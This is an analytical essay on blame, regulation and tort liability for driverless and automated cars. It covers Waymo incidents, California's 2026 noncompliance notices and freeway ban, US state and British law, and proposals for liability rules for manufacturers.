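*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who watched and was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the crucial cases, the main driver headed for a pedestrian, the second driver failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died. Participants then rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed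 the two ratings together.

| Study | People compared | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description of the crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

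The human received more blame than the machine in all five studies, but the difference varied greatly. Study 5 deserves the most weight because it had the largest and most representative sample. Its blame scores were about 66 for the machine and 68.5 for the human. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the larger difference in Study 4 probably has more to do with who took part than with how people generally judge such crashes.

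When only one driver made a mistake, participants overwhelmingly blamed that driver. In the first study, an unnecessary intervention that killed a pedestrian raised a driver's blame score by 64 points, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made hardly any difference. So participants showed no general tendency to excuse machines.

Having a human in the car reduced the machine's share of the blame. A machine acting as the main driver scored 57 with a human partner and 68 with a machine partner, although it made the same mistake in both cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may react too mildly to faulty software when a person shares control. People may instead have blamed the carmaker more when it had supplied both drivers. The results fit Elish's idea but do not test it directly, because the human in these stories had a chance to prevent the death.

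People seem less lenient when the software drives alone. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, describes an earlier study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a driverless car crashed than when a human driver did. It also describes a study in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. But people still held them partly responsible even at high levels of automation.

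These findings are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues. People may blame a machine less when a person shares control, whereas with a driverless car they can blame only the machine and the organisations behind it. The way researchers ask about blame may also affect the results. *The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that people can judge two parties differently when they rate them side by side than when they rate only one.

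### Does using a machine lessen punishment?

A manager who hands a task to a machine might hope to escape blame if it fails. Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own answers. In one group the alternative was another participant's answers, and in the other it was those of an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. A computer picked one answer at random, and a third person received extra money if it was correct.

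That third person could add up to 40 units to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away, with ten units worth one euro. They set an amount for each possible choice and result before learning what had happened. The average amounts after a wrong answer were:

| Group | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 (p = 0.559) |
| Could delegate to a machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 (p = 0.041) |

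Even people whose choice led to a wrong answer received a small reward on average, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Those who delegated to a machine got about 44 cents more than those who relied on themselves. Delegating to a person made no clear difference to the reward.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested each group separately, and only one result fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only just. To show that machines protect people better than human delegates do, they would have to compare 4.43 with 0.97. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so chance could easily explain the difference.

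Participants didn't seem to expect any protection either. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could also be due to chance. People who thought they had made more errors delegated more often, which was good for the person whose money was at stake.

A newer experiment found no such protection. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They punished them less if the advice had been selfish, and more if it had been generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although participants considered people who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible. Taking advice is different from delegating, because the person makes the final decision, but the two experiments together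 give little reason to believe that using a machine reliably reduces punishment.

### From surveys to courts and employers

With surveys, Awad and colleagues could isolate the effect of changing a driver from human to machine by keeping everything else the same, which no court can do. They worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when a human driver also erred, and suggest that federal safety rules may work better than leaving the standards to juries. Their representative sample offers only slight support for this, since we cannot tell from a 2.6-point difference in blame how often a jury would reach a different verdict.

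Jurors also have a different task from the study's participants. The researchers told participants that both drivers had made mistakes, whereas in court the main dispute may be whether the software made one. Jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case. Many cases, including the one in Tempe, never reach a jury. Researchers who want to study how prosecutors decide whom to charge would have to ask prosecutors rather than the public.

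Surveys reveal even less about employers. A company deciding whether to dismiss a safety driver after a crash may be partly at fault. It may also want to protect its product's reputation, and it can usually replace a driver more cheaply than it can fix the software. A survey participant has none of these motives. Disciplinary records would be better evidence if they showed what happened to drivers who made similar mistakes with and without automation. Researchers could also give managers the same crash file and vary whether their own company had built the software.

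## The driver's legal duties when no person is driving

Traffic law places most duties on the driver. A driver must have a licence, obey the rules of the road, stop and help after a crash, and follow a police officer's directions. Drivers who break the rules can be fined and get points on their licence, and those who kill somebody through dangerous driving can go to prison. Legislators wrote these rules for human drivers, so a state that allows cars with nobody at the wheel has to assign each duty to someone else or leave it unassigned.

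California has dealt with most of them. In early December 2026, the position there was:

| Duty or penalty | With a human driver | With a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The driver passes a test | The company gets a permit |
| Obeying traffic rules | The driver | The software drives, and the company must correct its errors |
| Ticket for a moving violation | The driver pays a fine | The company gets a notice, with no set fine |
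| Points | The driver can lose the licence | No points, but the state can restrict or withdraw the permit |
| Stopping after a crash | The driver | The software |
| Helping an injured person | The driver | Remote staff can call for help, but nobody in the car has to give any |
| Following police directions | The driver | The software, or remote staff whom the officer can speak to |
| Criminal charge for dangerous driving | The driver | No clear replacement |

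The permit takes much more work than a driving licence. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each stage of testing takes 500,000 miles. The company must also prepare a structured argument that its vehicles are safe.

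Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is, by itself, weak evidence that a system is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the places where its cars operate. A system as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and one three times as dangerous would have a 57% chance.

### Ticketing an empty car

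In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of police officers in San Bruno, California. The officers had nobody to ticket, because police could cite only a licensed person for a moving violation, as Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

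Parking tickets avoid this problem because they go to the car's owner. Waymo got 4,178 of them in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, for nearly $1 million in fines, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

Speed cameras also identify a car by its number plate, so the owner can be penalised whether a person or a machine was driving. When Waymo's permits to test its software in New York expired in the spring of 2026, people took over the driving, and one car got nine speed-camera tickets in about five weeks. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which tracked the cars, found that they had not driven recklessly when the software was in control. No camera caught the U-turn in San Bruno, so the owner could not be penalised this way.

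California's legislature had already passed a remedy in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Police can now issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company that makes the driving system. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer who sees a violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
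2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the police send it to the company.
3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed to put people at risk of injury.
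4. If the company fails to do so, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. This is better evidence than most traffic courts have about a human driver, whom they can only ask what happened. In this respect, the notice provides more answerability than a ticket.

A notice is a weaker penalty than a ticket. It carries no specified fine (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), whereas a person who gets a ticket has to pay and can lose their licence after several violations. The legislature also set no financial or criminal punishment for a company that accumulates notices (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026). Groveman said the DMV could restrict or suspend a permit if a company could not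 correct a problem or kept breaking the rules, but no fixed number of notices triggers this.

Another weakness of the procedure is that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on the company to hand over the complaint against itself. The California State Assembly paper adds that it is unclear how police could check that the company had done so. A company that failed to forward a notice would risk its permit only if someone found out. The state could fix this cheaply by having officers file the notice electronically with both the company and the DMV.

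It could also publish the notices. No official count seems to have appeared in the first five months, so the public cannot tell how many notices police have issued.

### Following directions in an emergency

A police officer can wave a human driver away from a fire or shout at them through the window. With a driverless car, the officer may have to reach someone at the company first. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. In Austin, as many as five Waymos got in the way of police and emergency crews responding to a shooting, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*

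California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials call a dedicated phone line or use the car's two-way voice link. The person who answers must be able to see what the car is doing. Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area as closed. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars out and must keep others from entering. A car averaging 15 mph can travel half a mile in that time, enough to leave a city block unless a fire engine is blocking its way.

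A single message can redirect a whole fleet of driverless cars, which is easier than having an officer at a roadblock turn human drivers away one by one. But an officer at a junction still relies on the car to recognize a raised hand, and Waymo's cars have not always done so. In November 2026, the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. It did not yet have a fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

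The state has since added a fine for the most serious delays. Senate Bill 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

### Helping an injured child

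On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the street from between two vehicles. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph, in a 25 mph zone that began about 40 feet before the spot. It braked but hit her with the right side of its front end, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

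NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that a Waymo remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The agency has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

California law requires a driver who injures someone to stop, identify themselves and give reasonable help, including getting the person to a doctor if necessary. In Santa Monica, the software stopped the car and an assistant about 2,000 miles away called for help. Nobody from Waymo was there to kneel beside the girl, tell her to sit still, or keep other cars away from her, so that kind of help had to come from people who happened to be on the street.

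This arrangement worked because she was not badly hurt and the crash was easy to recognise. Neither was true in the Cruise crash. A driver who got out would have found the woman trapped under the car, but a remote assistant can rely only on the car's cameras.

Remote help also has some advantages. A human driver may panic, flee or be injured, while a remote assistant is not at risk of injury, has no reason to panic or flee, and can follow a checklist.

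Until now, California has not required companies to send anyone to the scene of a crash, as *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) noted in arguing for SB 1246 on behalf of the state's cities. The new law's requirements for local support staff take effect in 2028. CalMatters summarised a June version of the bill that would have made companies dispatch a local technician as soon as they learned of a crash. A technician can move a car and talk to the police but will rarely arrive before an ambulance, so the first few minutes will still depend on bystanders.

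It is also unclear who would commit a crime if the car drove away. A human driver who leaves an injured child in the road can be prosecuted for hit-and-run, but software cannot be prosecuted, and an assistant who never received an alert has done nothing wrong. Prosecutors could charge the company, but they would generally have to find employees whose conduct was criminal, and a company cannot go to jail. The federal criminal case after the Cruise crash was about the false report, not the dragging. In the version of SB 1246 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) examined in April, breaking the bill's rules would lead to civil penalties but would not be a crime.

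### Why California barred Waymo from its freeways

Under its earlier rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. According to the California State Assembly paper, it had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV avoided a full suspension by getting the company to agree to halve its fleet. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such a cut, or restrict a company's cars to certain places, hours, weather or types of road.

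In May 2026, a passenger named Elliot Slade wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026) that a Waymo had driven through cones on a closed freeway and sped past construction trucks with police in pursuit. Waymo stopped its freeway rides. In June, it recalled almost 4,000 cars that could drive past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It later resumed freeway rides.

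Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as Maxwell (2026) described from video in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

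On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Groveman called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem.

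*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame and no car had hit anything. That is true, but a regulator who waits for a car to hit a road worker acts too late. Three cars made the same mistake at one closure, which suggests a flaw in their shared software that could have sent a fourth car in behind them.

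The DMV's stated reason for the ban did not depend on police having issued a notice. The department's power to restrict a permit is separate, so it could have imposed the same ban even if the notices had never existed. For a dangerous pattern like this one, that power matters far more than the notices that replace traffic tickets.

California's freeway ban applied only in that state, but Waymo also left the freeways in its other cities, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In late November, Waymo issued a recall whose only remedy for now is to keep all its cars off freeways. One state's decision about a fleet therefore changed how cars drove in Phoenix and Miami, which a judge could not do by suspending one Californian's licence.

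### Calling the system or its owner the driver

Other American states have kept the ordinary traffic ticket and changed the legal definition of the driver. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the driving system counts as the vehicle's operator when police and courts assess whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. If a Waymo carrying an Uber customer passes a stopped school bus in Austin, the operator is the system's owner, not Uber or the passenger. Since May 2026, companies have also needed the state's authorisation to run commercial driverless vehicles.

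Florida law treats the engaged driving system as the operator, which makes it clear that a passenger is not driving. But software cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so an officer cannot tell from the definition alone where to send the ticket.

Georgia law defines an operator to include any person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with its system engaged. A "person" in law can be a company, which is the sensible reading for a robotaxi. Read literally, the definition could also cover a passenger who taps a button to start the ride.

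The same shortcut causes trouble with duties that require a body. Texas law requires the automated vehicle, or any human operator, to do what drivers must do after a crash, including giving reasonable help to the injured, but a car cannot bandage a wound. Georgia's more realistic law is satisfied if a driverless car stays at the scene and someone promptly contacts the police on the operator's behalf with the required information. That is almost exactly what happened in Santa Monica. A company can fulfil this duty, but it is smaller than a human driver's.

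### Britain's division of the driver's role

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's role instead of giving it all to a single substitute. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

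Some of these cars will carry a *user-in-charge*, a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. That person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light while they read a newspaper. They still have to be fit to drive, because the car may signal them to take over, and their immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. They also keep duties unrelated to steering, such as making sure the car is insured.

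If a car has no such person, a *licensed operator* must oversee the journey and deal with problems like breakdowns. The regulator can fine either company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with a heavier penalty if it leads to a death or serious injury. This offence is meant for conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports.

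The immunity directly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone. It would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, though, because it covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and hers was a test car.

Responsibility for a crash depends largely on how clearly the car hands back control. Suppose it gives a warning ten seconds before it reaches roadworks, and the user-in-charge is slow to look up. The company is responsible for a crash during those ten seconds, but the user-in-charge may be responsible for one after that. Deciding who is responsible will require an accurate record of when the warning began, and the company's equipment will have made that record.

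None of this protects British motorists yet. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services starting earlier under separate permits.

An illegal U-turn like the one in San Bruno would therefore have different consequences in each place:

| Place | Who answers for the U-turn | Main penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
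| California | The maker of the driving system | A notice, and possible limits on its permit | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | An ordinary traffic fine | Yes |
| Florida | The driving system, as the legal operator | Unclear from the definition alone | Yes |
| Georgia | Whoever caused the car to move | An ordinary traffic fine | Yes |
| Britain | The authorised company or licensed operator | A fine or limits on its authorisation | Planned for 2027 |

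### Points on a licence or limits on a fleet

A human driver in California who gets four points in a year can lose their licence, and most moving violations are worth one point. The same rule would make no sense for a fleet. Suppose human drivers get one ticket per 100,000 miles and a company's cars get one per million. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the company would reach four points in its first week, even though its cars get a tenth as many tickets per mile as human drivers.

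A fair rule for a fleet has to use the rate of violations per mile. California can now calculate that rate because the DMV's new rules require companies to report their mileage even after testing ends. But the recorded number of violations still depends on what police happen to see and on companies passing on the notices.

Ordinary fines would hardly influence a large company. Suppose fixing a flaw would cost $2 million, and police ticket the company's cars 50 times a year because of it. At $300 a ticket, the company would pay $15,000 a year. Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco came to about $54,000 a month while it was providing more than a million trips a month in California, or roughly five cents a trip.

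The threat of losing access to a market is much stronger. If the company sees a 10% chance of a restriction that would cost it $40 million, the expected loss is $4 million, and the $2 million fix is worth making. At 2%, the expected loss is $800,000, and the company may put off the fix. The deterrent depends on whether the company believes the regulator will act. This is the best argument for California's graduated powers. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a service that many people use every day, but it can bar the service from freeways with far less disruption.

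Deterrence also assumes that the company knows how to comply. A motorist with three points can slow down. Waymo had a strong reason to stay out of construction zones after May, when it had already lost its freeway rides once, but its cars still drove into them that autumn. This was most likely because its engineers had not solved the problem, rather than because the company did not care. If so, a larger penalty might only have made Waymo wait longer before going back. The ban still protects road workers by keeping the cars away from them.

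Limits on a fleet also affect people who did nothing wrong. Taking away a careless driver's licence probably makes the roads safer, but when a regulator suspends a fleet that is safer than human drivers, some of its passengers will travel with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so moving 5 million miles of city trips to human drivers would lead to about 15 more injury crashes. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show whether the November ban has the same drawback, but it does suggest that the DMV was right to close the freeways and leave the city service running.

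## Who pays for harm, and what the liability rule makes them do

A state can restrict a dangerous fleet, but that does not pay the hospital bills of people the fleet has already injured. They have to claim compensation under tort law, which covers harm that one party does to another. The rules about who pays also affect how carefully people drive and how much companies spend on safety. If a person and a machine can do the same job, differences in those rules may even determine which one a company uses.

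### How a driver's carelessness reaches a company

The victim of an ordinary crash usually has to prove *negligence*, that the driver failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under *vicarious liability*, if the driver was an employee doing their job, the employer must pay too, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, can influence how employees do it, and is more likely than the driver to have the money.

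Vicarious liability generally does not extend to independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. Abbott (2018) points out in *The Reasonable Computer* that a business can therefore limit its liability by using contractors, although courts do not always accept the contractor label. Uber treats its drivers as contractors and has long maintained that it is not liable for their misconduct, according to Fortune (2026).

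In February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix held Uber liable and awarded $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, a passenger who alleged that her driver had raped her during a trip in Tempe in November 2023. The verdict rested on the theory of *apparent authority*. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) explains that, under this theory, a company can be liable for a contractor if its own conduct leads customers to reasonably believe that the contractor is acting for it. One of Dean's lawyers argued that Uber spends billions of dollars to make riders feel that they are riding with Uber.

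The same jury rejected claims that Uber had been negligent about safety or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026). Uber therefore has to pay for what the driver did, not for any failing of its own. Its lawyers said the driver had passed several background checks, according to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*.

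Uber said it would appeal. The trial was a test case, which helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth but does not bind other juries. Uber faces almost 3,000 such claims and won one in a California state court in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026).

If verdicts like this one stand, Uber will have a reason to pay for any measure that prevents more harm than it costs, such as recording inside the car. It will have another reason to prefer driverless cars, since they have no driver who could assault a passenger. A passenger hurt in a Waymo booked through Uber might try the apparent-authority argument, but it would be weaker because the app shows riders that a Waymo is coming.

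### When software drives

Software cannot be an employee, so the victim of a driverless car usually has to claim against the company that made it. Under American product liability law, as Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, explain, a product can be defective in three ways:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own design, such as an alarm that fails to sound when it should.
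- A *design defect* makes every copy of the product unreasonably dangerous.
- A *warning defect* is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings.

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, so the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. But a mistake in driving software is normally in every copy, which makes it a question of design. In many states, the victim then has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the crash.

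Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist because low sun hid the bicycle from its cameras. The cyclist's experts have to show that better software would have detected the bicycle, and the company's experts will dispute it. If a human had been driving, the cyclist would only have to show that the driver did not look properly. Abraham and Rabin expect such trials to become needlessly expensive as the software grows more complex. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the more optimistic argument that negligence and product liability already provide the basic legal tools.

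A person and software can also share responsibility. In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he bent down to look for it, the car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was injured.

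In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $42.6 million and punitive damages of $200 million. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

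The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July it filed a brief for a coalition of business groups, arguing that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

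Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else behaved worse.

The size of the award is harder to defend as a deterrent. Punitive damages can make up for cases in which a company escapes payment. If it pays for only one in five of the crashes it should pay for, each award has to be five times as large to deter it as much as paying for all of them would. Tesla's total is 5.7 times its share of the loss, which would be right if it escaped payment in about five out of six such cases, but nobody has shown that it does.

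### When the injurer cannot pay

Someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose a driver has a 0.002 chance each year of causing a crash that does $1,000,000 of harm. Taking more care would cut the chance to 0.001 but cost the driver $400 a year in time and effort. Expected harm would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 a year, so society would gain $1,000 at a cost of $400.

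A driver who can pay at most $300,000 sees it differently. The expected payment falls only from $600 to $300, and nobody spends $400 to save $300. In general, an injurer takes a precaution if

`(p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A) > c`

Here *p₀* and *p₁* are the chances of a crash without and with the precaution, *H* is the harm, *A* is the most the injurer can be made to pay, and *c* is the cost of the precaution. This driver would find the extra care worthwhile only with more than $400,000 to lose.

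Now suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless cars with the same crash risk and can get the same reduction with software that costs $1,000,000 a year.

| Who chooses the precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly payments avoided | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who can pay in full | $400 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Driver who can pay $300,000 | $400 | $300 | No |
| Fleet that pays in full | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | Yes |
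| Fleet that pays at most $300,000 a crash | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | No |

The fleet's advantage comes from its money, not from being a machine. With its liability capped, it behaves as badly as the driver.

A company can cap its own liability by dividing its business among separate corporations. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York pedestrian hit by a taxi sued an owner who had split his business into ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that the facts alleged were not enough to make the owner pay personally. A robotaxi company could limit its liability in the same way by putting its cars into subsidiaries with few assets, unless the state required enough insurance.

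Liability therefore encourages precaution only when it falls on someone who can both choose the precaution and pay for the harm. Vicarious liability adds such a party, the employer. If a company employs 3,000 drivers like the one above and must pay for their crashes in full, it saves $3,000,000 a year by getting them all to take more care. It could pay them $1,200,000 for the effort and still have up to $600 per driver left for monitoring. If the drivers are contractors and the company owes nothing for their crashes, it doesn't have this financial reason to make them more careful.

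Insurance can have the same effect. An insurer that covers the driver in full and can observe the extra care could cut the premium by $1,000. If it cannot observe the care, it has no reason to cut the premium, and the driver saves nothing (this is moral hazard again). Abraham and Rabin write that victims almost never pursue a driver's own assets, so liability affects drivers mainly through later insurance prices. They consider that a weak incentive.

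A company with a large fleet may also be unable to pay for the harm if its cars fail together. Suppose a company could pay $50 million in total, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in its software will cause 200 crashes and $200 million of harm. A $1 million test that removed the risk would prevent $2 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the company's expected payments by only $500,000, so the company would skip the test.

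### One standard of care for people and computers

Abbott thinks the law should judge a computer by what it did, as it would judge a person. He compares three accidents with a crane:

1. A human operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by.
2. The crane tips over in normal use and lands on a passer-by.
3. A computer operating the crane misjudges where to put the frame and drops it on a passer-by.

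When a computer operating a crane makes a mistake, the law treats the computer as a defective product, just as it would treat a faulty crane. Abbott argues that the mistake is more like a human operator's, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same error. He would apply negligence to the computer if its manufacturer could show that it was safer on average than a person. The manufacturer would still pay any damages.

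Abbott's main argument is that stricter rules for machines slow down the replacement of people who are more dangerous than the machines. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott would therefore accept a weaker incentive to improve the machine in return for faster adoption.

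The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that liability costs hold back adoption much. Waymo has built a fleet of thousands of cars under the existing rules. Abbott's test could also be expensive to apply. If a company predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed that the real figure was one per 50 million, he would return the company to strict liability. Each major software update could reopen the dispute over the real death rate.

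Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a simpler liability rule. The law would treat the driving system as a "computer driver", hold it to the standard of an attentive and unimpaired human driver, and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. Someone hit by a car that ran a red light could prove negligence by showing that the car ran the light, without needing software experts. The manufacturer could not use a good average safety record as a defense.

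This is a clear advantage because a good average can hide a particular danger. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that a car that reduces overall risk is acceptable only if it also avoids negligent driving and doesn't shift risk onto vulnerable people.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman want rules that state who is mainly responsible at each moment as control passes between software and a person. They fear that without such rules, a manufacturer could use the person's presence to shield itself from claims.

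A shared negligence standard has two weaknesses. Someone injured in a crash that no careful driver could have avoided gets no compensation, although this is equally true when a person was driving. The standard also gives a company little reason to do better than a careful human. For example, a company might not be negligent for leaving out radar, even if radar could detect a pedestrian in fog that no person could see through. Abbott proposes raising the standard over time, until courts compare both people and computers with what a safe computer would have done. By then, a person might be liable despite their best efforts.

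### Making manufacturers pay without a defect

Abraham and Rabin propose that manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 cars pay into a national fund, which would compensate anyone whose injury arose from the operation of such a car, whether or not the car was defective. The fund would cover medical bills, lost wages and fixed amounts for serious pain and suffering. In return, victims would lose the right to sue over defects in the car. The proposal is modeled on workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault.

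The cyclist hidden by the low sun would receive money without having to hire experts. A few people would still get nothing, such as a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car. The fund would not cover property damage or injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install updates.

Abraham and Rabin argue that manufacturers should bear the cost because passengers have no control over the driving. A manufacturer that pays for every injury also has a reason to look for ways to prevent crashes that nobody can yet prevent. It has no such reason under negligence, because it does not pay for those crashes. This incentive would weaken if the fund charged every manufacturer the same amount per car, so each company's payments would need to reflect its own crash record.

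One objection is that paying for every injury makes driverless cars more expensive and delays a safer technology. Abraham and Rabin reply that expected profits are too large for this to matter much, and that payments into a fund are easier to predict than jury verdicts.

But their proposal would start only when about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, because they think it unfair to put a new technology under different rules while most crashes still involve human drivers. In the United States, that would be roughly 70 million vehicles, and Waymo has fewer than 5,000.

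Abraham has since argued for a wider mix of liability rules. *Untangling AI Liability*, written with Sharkey, recommends negligence for some uses of AI and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others.

### Paying the state instead of the victim

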